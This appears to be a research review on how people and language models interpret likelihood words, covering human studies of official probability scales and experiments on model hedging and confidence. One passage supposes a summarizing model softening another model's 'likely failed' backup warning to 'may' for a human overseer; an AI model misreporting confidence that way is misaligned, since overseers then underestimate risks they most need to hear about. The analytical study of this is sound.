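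People interpret some likelihood words more reliably than others. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review of medical research, identified five terms that both laypeople and health professionals interpreted reliably. But people seem to be bad at noticing when a word has been misunderstood. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, cite evidence that people's judgments of whether they have communicated successfully are unrelated to whether they have.

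### Readers with an official scale in front of them

An organization can try to reduce these differences between readers by telling them what probabilities its terms stand for. David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from IPCC reports. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes the original design from 2009. One group read the sentences with no guidance, another could consult the IPCC's table of probability ranges, and a third saw the official range printed beside each term, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". Everyone then gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability each term was meant to convey. Printing the range in the sentence worked best.

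Even so, agreement was low. In a later experiment by the same team, 21% of best estimates fell within the official range when people had no table, 19% when they had one and 30% when the sentence contained the range. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports these figures, along with participants' average estimates of 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely". The IPCC's ranges for these words are below 33% and above 66%. In an international version with more than 11,000 people in 24 countries, agreement was 27% when people had a link to the table and 40% when the sentence contained the range. Participants followed the link only about one time in eight.

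The overlapping ranges of the IPCC scale may cause part of the problem. The subject also contributes, because people's readings varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Someone who doubts a forecast may report a lower number for "likely" even when asked what the authors meant, which is the confusion between perceived confidence and human confidence described earlier.

Ho and colleagues used Americans' readings of the bare words to set new boundaries for the scale, which put "likely" at 40–75%, and tested them on British and Australian readers of the IPCC sentences. On average, 43% of readers' best estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 27% and 25% within the official ranges in the two countries. The participants had the IPCC's table available, which may have pulled some of them away from the new ranges, but no choice of boundaries can do much about disagreement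 among readers.

The American scale did better in their test with intelligence analysts than the overall result suggests. Across all the phrases, British analysts' readings agreed with the American ranges 53% of the time and with Ho and colleagues' best alternative 79% of the time. Without the two most extreme phrases, "remote chance" and "almost certain", the American figure rose to 81%. The official ranges for those two are 1–5% and 95–99%, neither of which contains a multiple of ten. If the British analysts rated probabilities in steps of ten, as the Canadians did, their ratings could hardly have fallen within these ranges, whatever they thought the phrases meant.

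Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 ranges on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating, and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats.

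| Format | Average overlap with official range | Best estimates inside official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the cursor is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The overlap score is the width of the overlap between the reader's range and the official one, divided by the total span of both. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–90% shares 20 points with the official 55–80%, out of a span of 35, and scores 57%. A narrow range can score low even when it lies entirely within the official one. Someone who answers 65–75% has understood the word by the official standard but scores only 40%, and Mandel and Irwin prefer a measure that would give this reader 100%. The 32% for words alone therefore exaggerates the misunderstanding. The share of best estimates inside the official range is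 easier to interpret. When readers had only the word, about two in five best estimates fell outside that range.

The brackets helped mainly because people saw them. Fewer than half of the participants who were given a link to the table opened it, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences. Yet even when the range was printed in the sentence, 18% of best estimates fell outside it. Some of these misses must be due to carelessness, but some readers may prefer their own sense of a word to the official one.

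Mandel and Irwin also tested numbers without the word. They showed 1,202 Americans and Canadians NATO's scale, in which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%, and then a fictional forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the chance that half of them would survive (or die) as "likely" or "unlikely", as NATO's range for that word, or as both. Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of those who read only the word gave a best estimate within NATO's range, compared with 69% of those who read only the numbers and the same share of those who read both.

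People who read only words barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely". Their median estimate for each was close to 50%, and 37% of them answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw only numbers. Mandel and Irwin suggest that about one person in ten may be unable to translate such words into numbers at all, since 11% of the word-only group gave 50% as their best estimate with almost no range around it.

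I doubt the problem is as severe in ordinary reading. The forecast said *half* of the civilians would survive, and a confused participant could easily have taken 50% from that word. Wintle and colleagues' participants, who read more natural sentences, put "unlikely" at 29% and "likely" at 73% on average. The comparison between formats is more robust, because every group saw the same "half" and the advantage of numbers remained after Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who had answered about 50.

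### What shifts a reading

The probability that readers take a word to express also depends on context. Experiments by Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox in 1986 showed that the base rate, or how common the reader believes the event to be, affects how people interpret such words. "Snow is likely tomorrow" suggests a higher probability in Oslo in January than in Rome in April. Using the base rate helps readers guess whether it will snow, but not judge how sure the forecaster is. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which even weather forecasters, who learn official meanings for these words, varied as much as other people in their interpretations when the context changed.

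Severity matters partly because people soften bad news. Dhami and Mandel describe research in which participants had to tell a friend about a 50% chance that the friend's shares would lose value. Participants who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to call it "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform tended to use phrases like "evenly probable". In conversation, this tact can lead listeners to judge a serious outcome less probable than a mild one, so they have to guess why the speaker chose a phrase as well as what probability the speaker had in mind.

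A phrase can draw attention to the possibility that an event will happen, as "there is a chance" and "a slight hope" do, or to the possibility that it won't, as "doubtful" and "unlikely" do. Wintle and colleagues recount an experiment that described a medical treatment as having "some possibility" of success or its success as "quite uncertain". Nearly three times as many people endorsed the treatment when given the first description, although a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. An experiment that recorded only the probabilities people assign would miss this difference.

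People also disagree more about what negative phrases mean. In Wintle and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". There is less evidence that positive and negative phrases generally differ in how far from 50% people place them. Reagan and colleagues found that positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except for those with the word "chance", but Ho and colleagues' Canadian analysts put "likely" 23 points from 50% and "unlikely" 13.

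The evidence is also mixed on whether describing the outcome itself as good or bad affects how people read terms of likelihood. Some studies found that people distinguish high-likelihood from low-likelihood terms less well when the terms describe the chance of a failure. Mandel and Irwin found no such effect when they compared lives saved with lives lost.

Rapoport and colleagues tested whether adding "very" to a word shifts the whole curve of how well that word fits each probability. A shift described none of their 20 participants, but raising each fit score to a power described seven of them. A score of 0.5 might then fall to 0.25 while a score of 1 stays at 1, so "very likely" fits the best cases of "likely" equally well and the doubtful cases less well. The researchers found no pattern in the effects of "rather".

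Evidence on doubled hedges, such as Kent's "we believe it likely", is mostly indirect. Dhami and Mandel report that people multiply or average probabilities less accurately, and admit to guessing more often, when the probabilities are given in words rather than numbers. When people combine two separate forecasts given as numbers, they tend to average them, so two advisers who both say "70%" leave the listener at about 70%. With words, people tend to count the forecasts instead, so two advisers who both say "likely" can leave the listener more confident than either adviser. A reader who sees "likely" repeatedly in one report might make the same mistake, but that would need its own experiment.

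### The case for words, and the replies

People who send forecasts mostly prefer words, while those who receive them mostly prefer numbers. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service in which 99.9% of probabilistic forecasts used words. Words come more easily and avoid the false precision that Kent's "poets" objected to. Dhami and Mandel accept that words are often good enough, and perhaps ideal, in everyday conversation.

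For more serious matters, they reply that a writer can express vagueness in numbers too, for example as "60% to 80%". A range shows how unsure the writer is, while "likely" leaves the reader to guess. But readers also misinterpret ranges. Some take the upper end as the correct value, and others act only on the lower end. In one study, nearly half of the participants who received a range waited for more information before deciding, even though waiting was costly and they also had a best estimate. When a word appears with its official range, as in "likely (55–80%)", the range defines the word, but a reader may think that the analyst calculated it for this particular event.

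People with weaker numerical skills have more trouble with words of likelihood. In both Wintle and colleagues' and Mandel and Irwin's experiments, participants with better numerical skills followed the official scale more closely. The correlations were modest, at around 0.2, and may partly reflect the test, since everyone had to answer in numbers. Some communicators use words because they fear that less numerate readers will not understand numbers, but these results suggest that the switch does not help those readers.

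Senders may also prefer words for the less flattering reason that words are harder to check. If someone says "70%" a hundred times, anyone can count how many of the events happened, but someone who says "likely" can reply that they meant something else. Geopolitical forecasters have used feedback on their numerical forecasts to improve.

The experiments most clearly support using numbers to communicate a probability. This result is partly due to their design, because a participant who has just read "60% to 90%" needs only to repeat a figure from that range, though nearly a third of Mandel and Irwin's participants still failed to do this. It is less certain that numbers lead to better decisions, and older experiments gave mixed results. In one study that Dhami and Mandel cite, national security officials who received precise numbers did not make riskier or more overconfident decisions than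 those who received words, but they were more willing to gather further information.

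## Tests of what number a model attaches to a word

Psychologists' tests of likelihood terms work on language models with few changes. Researchers show a model a sentence such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", ask how probable Maria thinks this is, and compare the model's number with people's answers. This tests how the model interprets likelihood terms in other people's statements, not how it uses them in its own.

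### Reading what another speaker believes

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, compared ten models with 94 people in the United States. They combined 14 expressions of uncertainty with claims that nobody could check, like the one about Maria's boss, so that readers' own opinions about the claims wouldn't affect their answers. People answered on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five.

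An answer's score was the percentage of human answers that matched it. If a quarter of people take "likely" to mean 70%, a model that answers 70 scores 25. Always giving the most popular answer would score 27.6 on average. Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 scored 24.4. Individual people averaged 17.6, and seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than that. Two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, scored 11.1 and 8.1 and did not consistently give higher numbers to stronger expressions.

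People lose points on this measure because they disagree with one another, whereas the better models kept to a few popular answers for each expression, which made it easier for them to outscore a person. Such a model can stand in for the average reader, but its answers show little about how widely readers differ.

The models did worse when the statements could be checked against known facts. In a second experiment, the speaker expressed a belief about a trivia statement that was either true ("the nearest planet to the sun is Mercury") or false (the same sentence with Mars). The question was still what the speaker believed, so the statement's truth should not have affected the answer. Yet the six best models gave numbers that were on average 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much bigger difference than people showed. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. Kent thought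 this word expresses no odds, which may be why the models relied on the facts instead.

Belem and colleagues repeated the test with 400 statements from school science. Nine of the ten models again gave lower numbers for false statements than for true ones, by between 5.9 and 17.3 points. Llama 3 70B had the largest gap, even though it was one of the better models at reading uncheckable claims, so general skill with these words did not prevent the error. In the terms used earlier, the models confused perceived confidence with human confidence, because their numbers for how sure the speaker was depended partly on whether the claim was true.

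### When one model reads another's report

A model can also change how confident a claim sounds when it rewrites a text. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similar passages, each of which described scientists who found a conclusion "probable". The headline began "Scientists Conclude" when the conclusion was that human activities are the main driver of climate change, but it was "Study Suggests Possible Link" when the conclusion was that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. Someone who saw only the headlines would not learn that the scientists in the two passages were equally sure, though many editors would welcome the extra caution about a false claim.

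This matters for human oversight because models increasingly read and summarize one another's work. Suppose one model reports that a backup has "likely" failed, and a second model, which expects backups to work, summarizes the report for a human overseer. If the second model discounts the warning, it might write that the backup "may" have failed. The overseer could then interpret "may" correctly and still underestimate the first model's confidence. The discount is largest when a report contradicts the second model's expectations, and those are often the cases an overseer would most want to hear about.

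A reader may reasonably doubt a report. A second model with better information could usefully add a correction, provided it also passes on what the first model claimed. Belem and colleagues measured single readings, so their results don't show how much a hedge changes as it passes through several models.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that AI agents commonly pass each other a search query, a command or an intermediate answer without a hedge or any other indication of confidence. An agent that was nearly certain and one that was almost guessing can produce the same query, and the next agent can't tell how confident the sender was.

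### Eleven expressions on their own

Petridis and colleagues presented each expression without a speaker or a surrounding sentence. Their prompt asks for the probability that the event described by a word will happen, and explains that 0 means it definitely won't, 50 is a coin flip and 100 means it definitely will. They tested eleven expressions on 19 models, from small open ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and gave each model the prompt ten times per expression. They used Mosteller and Youtz's averages as the human benchmark.

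On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people did for most of the others. The gap was largest for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people, and the numbers for this word also varied most from model to model.

The size of the upward shift for other words is easiest to see in pairs of opposites. If "unlikely" is as far below 50% as "likely" is above it, the two ratings add up to 100%.

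| Pair | Sum for models | Sum for human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely + very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| Improbable + probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| Unlikely + likely | 95.7 | 85 |

The models' ratings of "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 10.7 points more than the human ratings, or about 5 points per word. For the other two pairs, the models' ratings are higher by about 4 points and 1 point per word. These differences are small compared with those between individual people. The gap was slightly larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues consider the evidence for this only suggestive.

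Whether the models' ratings are too high depends on the human benchmark. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people's average ratings for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 102, which is more than the models' 95.7. The gap for "possible" also shrinks from 14 points to about 5 when the models are compared with the 46% in Duan and colleagues' table of human ratings. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark comes from old studies and that people's usage may have changed. They also used only one wording of the prompt. The evidence that models order the words as people do is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rate them too high.

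In a second condition, the models also had to explain their number. This made most models' answers more consistent from one attempt to the next, but it did not remove the upward shift, and it led to some strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, on the grounds that it had no context, and once gave it 90%. For "almost certain", the open model gpt-oss-20b estimated how often the text of the prompt itself would occur in ordinary writing, and answered 1%. An average that includes answers like these doesn't describe what a word means to the model. Several leading models varied more on "possible" when they explained their number, perhaps because the word has more than one reading.

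### From a number to a word and back

In their third test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a random probability, asked it for a word or short phrase to describe that probability, and then asked in a separate query what probability the phrase stands for. If a model turns 72% into "likely" and "likely" into 75%, the error is 3 percentage points. Each model did this 150 times.

A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points, so a useful translation must have a smaller error than that. Even a perfectly consistent model will make some errors, because it has fewer phrases than there are numbers. With k phrases at evenly spaced values, the smallest possible average error is 25 ÷ k points.

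| Model | Distinct values recovered (k) | Smallest possible error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

Twelve of the 19 models had an average error below 10 points. Four had a larger error than they would have had by always answering 50, and Mistral 7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from a random pairing of its inputs and outputs. A small model like this can hardly be said to attach a particular number to a word. The larger models translate fairly consistently between words and numbers, but a model can pass this test with meanings that no human shares, as long as it uses the same meanings in both directions.

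### Gendered wording and Chinese prompts

Tang, Kejriwal and colleagues, writing in *npj Complexity*, report bigger differences between models and people. In *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, Kejriwal (2026) explains that the models agreed with people on extremes such as "impossible" but diverged sharply on words such as "maybe". Kejriwal gives the illustration of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. This 15-point gap is in the same direction as the average gap for "unlikely" and "likely" in Petridis and colleagues' data, but three times as large.

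The models' numbers also depended on details of the prompt unrelated to the likelihood term. When the researchers changed "he" to "she", the estimates often became more rigid, which Kejriwal attributes to biases in the training data. Human readers have some reason to consider the base rate of snow when they interpret a forecaster's "likely", but a change of pronoun seldom justifies a different estimate.

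The estimates also often shifted when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English. A Chinese expression and its usual English translation may not mean the same thing to people, so this shift need not be an error. Belem and colleagues raised this objection to a 2024 paper by Tang and colleagues, which compared GPT-4's answers to Chinese prompts with those of people in the US. A fair test would compare the model's Chinese answers with those of Chinese readers.

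Terranova and colleagues collected some of the human data for this by asking native speakers of seven languages to judge how sure a model sounded. Japanese speakers read the most confident expressions as weaker than speakers of the other languages did, and Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high values to the least confident ones. English and Chinese speakers did not differ significantly. But with only ten English and eight Chinese annotators, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't settle whether the models' shift was a mistake.

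### Scoring a model's hedges with a human table

Duan and colleagues studied the words that models write in their own answers. They first built a table of the numbers people attach to 115 expressions, using data from four earlier publications, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. The sources used different methods, so the researchers replaced ranges with their midpoints and converted seven-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table has some oddities, such as a lower value for "absolutely certain" (0.92) than for "certain" (0.96), presumably because the two figures come from different studies.

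They then prompted models to answer questions using expressions from a list, and used the table to score each answer. An answer containing both "I think it's" (0.63) and "likely" (0.655) gets their average, 0.64. Multiplying the two, as in Kent's example of doubled hedges, would have given 0.41.

In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, correct answers tended to get higher scores than incorrect ones (an AUC above 0.5). On science questions, GPT-4o's hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than two standard methods based on token probabilities or repeated sampling. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, its AUC was 0.41, meaning that correct answers tended to get lower scores than incorrect ones. Someone who read the hedges as people usually do would have done better to trust the less confident answers.

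### VOCAL: fitting the words to accuracy

If human values work badly, a researcher can look for values that work better. Duan and colleagues' method, VOCAL, gives each expression an adjustable value c between 0 and 1 and chooses the values that best predict which answers are correct. It minimizes the average over answers of

loss = −[z × log(c) + (1 − z) × log(1 − c)]

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and c is the average value of the expressions in that answer. A value of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the answer is correct and 1.61 if it is wrong, so the method punishes misplaced confidence heavily.

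Suppose "likely" appears alone in ten answers, six of which are correct. The total loss is −6 log(c) − 4 log(1 − c), which is smallest at c = 0.60, so the fitted value is the share of correct answers.

This share is unreliable for rare expressions, so VOCAL adds a smoothing term that pulls the values of similar expressions together:

smoothing = γ × sum over pairs of [similarity × (difference in value)²]

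The estimate for a rarely used expression can then draw on those for similar expressions. Duan and colleagues measure similarity by shared three-item sequences, which for single words can only mean sequences of letters. By this measure, "likely" shares nothing with "probable" but four of six sequences with its opposite, "unlikely". The smoothing is too weak to help or hurt much. With their setting of γ = 0.005, the 0.355 difference between GPT-4o's values for "likely" and "very likely" adds less than 0.001 to the loss.

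VOCAL raised GPT-4o's AUC on the math problems from 0.41 to around 0.6. In five of six comparisons, it beat two other methods that need only a single answer, and it often did about as well as methods that need several answers. On one set of hard math problems, VOCAL reached an AUC of 0.715 using DeepSeek-V3.1's hedges, compared with 0.567 for the better of the two single-answer methods. A model's hedges can therefore contain useful information that people miss when they read them in the usual way.

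The values for GPT-4o on science questions are far from human ones.

| Expression | Fitted to GPT-4o's accuracy | Human table |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Sure | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |

Here "I think" ranks above "almost certain", and an answer that the model calls "very likely" is apparently more likely to be wrong than right. Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that models and people understand the words differently. It seems better described as evidence that the model's choice of words is a poor guide to its accuracy, at least for people without the fitted table.

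Such a table may also fail on other kinds of questions. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, calculated how often answers with each expression were correct for seven models on seven datasets. When they used these figures to predict accuracy on new questions from the same dataset, the average calibration error was 8 points. On other datasets it was 18 points, slightly worse than for the models' stated numbers. The accuracy of answers with a given expression also tended to rise with the model's overall accuracy on a dataset (average correlation 0.76). A fitted value for "almost certain" therefore partly measures how easy the questions were, and an overseer who learned it from science questions could be badly misled about legal ones.

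### Reading a word and using it

Several of these studies tested GPT-4o. It came close to people in interpreting what other speakers meant, and it converted numbers into words and back with an average error of 7 points. But the answers it called "very likely" were wrong more often than right. These results are compatible because the first two concern how the model handles a word or number that someone supplies, while the third depends on which word it chooses for its own answers and how often those answers are correct.

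A third kind of test, between these two, has the model choose a word for a known probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models sets of 100 risk estimates, for events such as floods and drug reactions, and had them choose one of seven terms from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always chose the same term for the same estimates, and the probability differed by an average of 8 points from the middle of the range that experts assign to the term. For seven of the other models, the average difference was 24 to 41 points.

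All nine models tended to choose words that were too strong, which seems to conflict with Petridis and colleagues' result. If a model attaches a higher probability to "likely" than people do, it should use the word only for higher probabilities, and so choose words that sound too weak. But the tendency was negligible in GPT-5.4, at 1 point, and most of the others were small models of the kind that failed the test from number to word and back. The scoring could also explain part of the apparent overstatement. The middle of the IPCC's range for "likely" is 83%, so a model that follows the scale and calls a 75% chance "likely" would be scored as overstating it by 8 points.

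The models also had to describe how certain each risk estimate was, judging by how widely the 100 figures varied. This kind of certainty is closer to what intelligence analysts call the confidence level. Even GPT-5.4 did poorly on this task, and all the models defaulted to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". But they had no official scale for these phrases, and a human reader wouldn't have one either.

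For a human reader, the most important link is between a model's internal confidence and the word it chooses. In Petridis and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 converted numbers to words and back with an average error of under 5 points. But Liu and Cohan found that the internal confidence behind each of GPT-5's hedges shifts from one dataset to another. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that GPT-5 can match words to numbers well but doesn't reliably apply those words to its own uncertainty.

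Liu and Cohan also found that models' internal confidence hardly varies with the hedge they use. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of internal confidence across expressions was on average 8% of the mean. If the mean were 0.80, most expressions would be within about 0.06 of it. Some clustering is expected, since a model rarely gives an answer in which it has low confidence. But a person who reads "almost certain" as 0.92 and "I think" as 0.63 would infer a large difference in confidence between two answers when the model's confidence in them may be nearly the same.

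This limits what researchers can learn about people from the reading tests. Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient will underestimate a risk that a model calls "unlikely", because the model attaches a higher number to the word than the patient does. That follows only if the model also uses the word for that higher number in its own answers, and the studies of models' answers give little reason to assume it does. To learn how people interpret a model's hedges, researchers have to show the hedges to people. The reading tests apply most directly when a model is the reader, such as when it summarizes a report or grades another model's answer.

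## Experiments in which people judge how sure a model is

People who read a model's explanation of its answer are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, even when the model's internal confidence separates them fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues compared the two on the same answers in a 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* study of 301 native English speakers in the United States. Their participants reported their own confidence in the answers, while Terranova and colleagues collected ratings of perceived confidence from fewer readers but in seven languages.

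### What readers learn from a default explanation

In Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini, which is labeled GPT-4o in the paper. The researchers asked the models to explain their answers but didn't mention certainty. One typical explanation began "The answer is [A] Velocity" and then gave the physics without hedging.

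| Model | AUC, internal confidence | AUC, readers | ECE, internal confidence | ECE, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The readers' AUC was only slightly better than guessing and 0.14 to 0.19 below that of the model's internal confidence, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap. The gap may be slightly exaggerated, because their printed formula for AUC gives no credit for ties. If they applied it literally, it would lower the readers' AUC for giving two answers the same round number.

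The calibration gap, measured here as the difference between the readers' and the model's expected calibration error (ECE), varies more. Readers' errors on the multiple-choice questions came mainly from overconfidence. On the trivia questions, their ECE was only 0.02 higher than the model's.

The choice of questions may also have made readers look more overconfident than they would normally be. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of internal confidence about evenly, so they included many that were hard for the model. GPT-4o answered 85% of a larger set of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who trusted the model according to its usual accuracy would have been 22 points too confident. The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, since PaLM 2 did almost equally well on the full set (51%) and the selected one (50%), and its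 readers had the largest calibration error. It also doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because a general belief that the model is usually right raises confidence in correct and incorrect answers alike.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who expected to score above 50% on a topic were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it (an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest). This result is only weak evidence about real experts, since people can expect to score above 50% without being experts.

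### Changing the wording and the length

The second experiment tested whether readers respond to hedges when an explanation contains them. The researchers combined each of the three prompted wordings ("sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure") with each of three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest versions had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Each of 179 new participants rated 40 answers in a mixture of the nine styles.

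For all three models, people were least confident when the wording was "not sure", more confident when it was "somewhat sure", and most confident when it was "sure". The Bayes factor for each comparison was over 100, meaning that the data were more than 100 times as probable if the wordings differed in effect as they were if the wordings did not. The researchers assigned the wordings without regard to whether the answer was right, so the difference must come from the text.

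Readers' lower confidence need not come from the hedge alone. The "not sure" prompt also asked the model to explain why it was unsure, and GPT-3.5 sometimes made up poor reasons. In a question about two carts that collide and stick together, it said that they might move in different directions. A reader could lose confidence because of the bad physics rather than the words "I am not completely sure". The nine-word versions avoid this problem. An additional experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, partly avoids it too. The results followed the same pattern.

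Long explanations also made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of certainty. But the extra text did not help people recognize wrong answers. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, with a Bayes factor of about 4 in favor of no difference. Both values are close to chance partly because of the experiment's design, in which the hedges were unrelated to the model's internal confidence. Still, people apparently rarely used the reasons in a long explanation to spot a wrong answer, although they could have.

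Steyvers and colleagues interpret the length effect as a sign of shallow reading, in which people use length as a cue to quality. This is plausible, but the effect is on people's own confidence in the answers. The experiment did not measure how confident people thought the model was, and length may not affect that.

Participants agreed only moderately on how much the styles should matter. The researchers averaged each person's ratings for each of the nine styles and correlated these averages between people. The mean correlation was about 0.55 for the two multiple-choice groups and 0.34 for the trivia group. Some of the apparent disagreement is noise, because each person rated 40 answers across nine styles, so each average comes from only four or five ratings.

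### Choosing the wording from internal confidence

If readers respond to hedges, a model could inform them by hedging when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues tested a rule with two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, where p is the internal confidence:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

The researchers simulated this rule with the data from the second experiment, so no participant used a model that followed it. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the rule. For example, the rule assigns "somewhat sure" to a GPT-3.5 answer with an internal confidence of 0.70, so they kept the ratings from people who had read that version and discarded those from people who had read "sure" or "not sure". Roughly a third of the ratings remained, because each question appeared about equally often in each wording.

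In this subset, readers' AUC was 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o, which closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap. Their ECE fell to 0.15, 0.23 and 0.11, respectively. For GPT-4o, readers' judgments were slightly better calibrated than the model's internal confidence.

The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on these same data, which makes the benefit look larger than it would be on new questions. The bias is probably not severe, since the average results across all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5 (AUC 0.65, ECE 0.20) were still better than those with default explanations.

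A more practical difficulty is that the best thresholds differed between models.

| Model | θ₁ | θ₂ | Wording at p = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | "not sure" |
| PaLM 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | "somewhat sure" |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.60 | "sure" |

This is somewhat justified, because GPT-4o's internal confidence tended to be too low and the other two models' too high. But "sure" would then correspond to a different internal confidence in each model, and someone who used all three couldn't tell.

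When the researchers applied the rule to the multiple-choice data, participants judged the model better, but their own answers were no more accurate than before. Someone who learns that answer A is doubtful still has to choose among B, C and D, and these participants didn't know enough to do that. The warning is more useful to an overseer who can look up the answer, ask a specialist or withhold approval.

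Together, the two experiments suggest that people misjudge a model's confidence mainly because the text conveys it poorly. Readers who see a hedge adjust their confidence in the right direction, and when the hedge reflects the model's internal confidence, they become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Default explanations give them little to go on, because they sound much the same whether the model's internal confidence is 0.4 or 0.9. The experiments don't show whether readers adjust by the right amount, because "somewhat sure" had no intended value to compare with their interpretation. Readers could therefore have misunderstood the hedges in all these results, as the reader did in the bridge example.

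Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations can be uninformative even when its internal confidence is informative. They propose that training on human preferences rewards long and convincing text, and that once a model has given an answer, it tends to continue with words that support it. Their prompt may also have contributed, since it supplied the answer and asked the model to explain it. An ordinary chat reply might express more doubt.

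### Whether newer studies find the same

All three models are now old, and no one seems to have directly repeated the experiment with a current one, though some studies from 2026 repeat parts of it.

The closest experiment, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), used problems from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

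| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

When people make yes-or-no judgments on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the share of correct judgments equals the AUC. These results therefore correspond to an AUC of 0.54 to 0.60, close to the 0.59 and 0.60 for default explanations in the older study. In this respect, the finding has held up with a newer model, harder questions and payment for accuracy.

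Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this only partly. The full reasoning led people to accept more right answers but no more wrong ones, so it seems to have helped a little. But with only 25 participants per condition and about 200 judgments, the difference between 54% and 60% correct could easily be due to chance, as could the apparent advantage of giving arguments on both sides.

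*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

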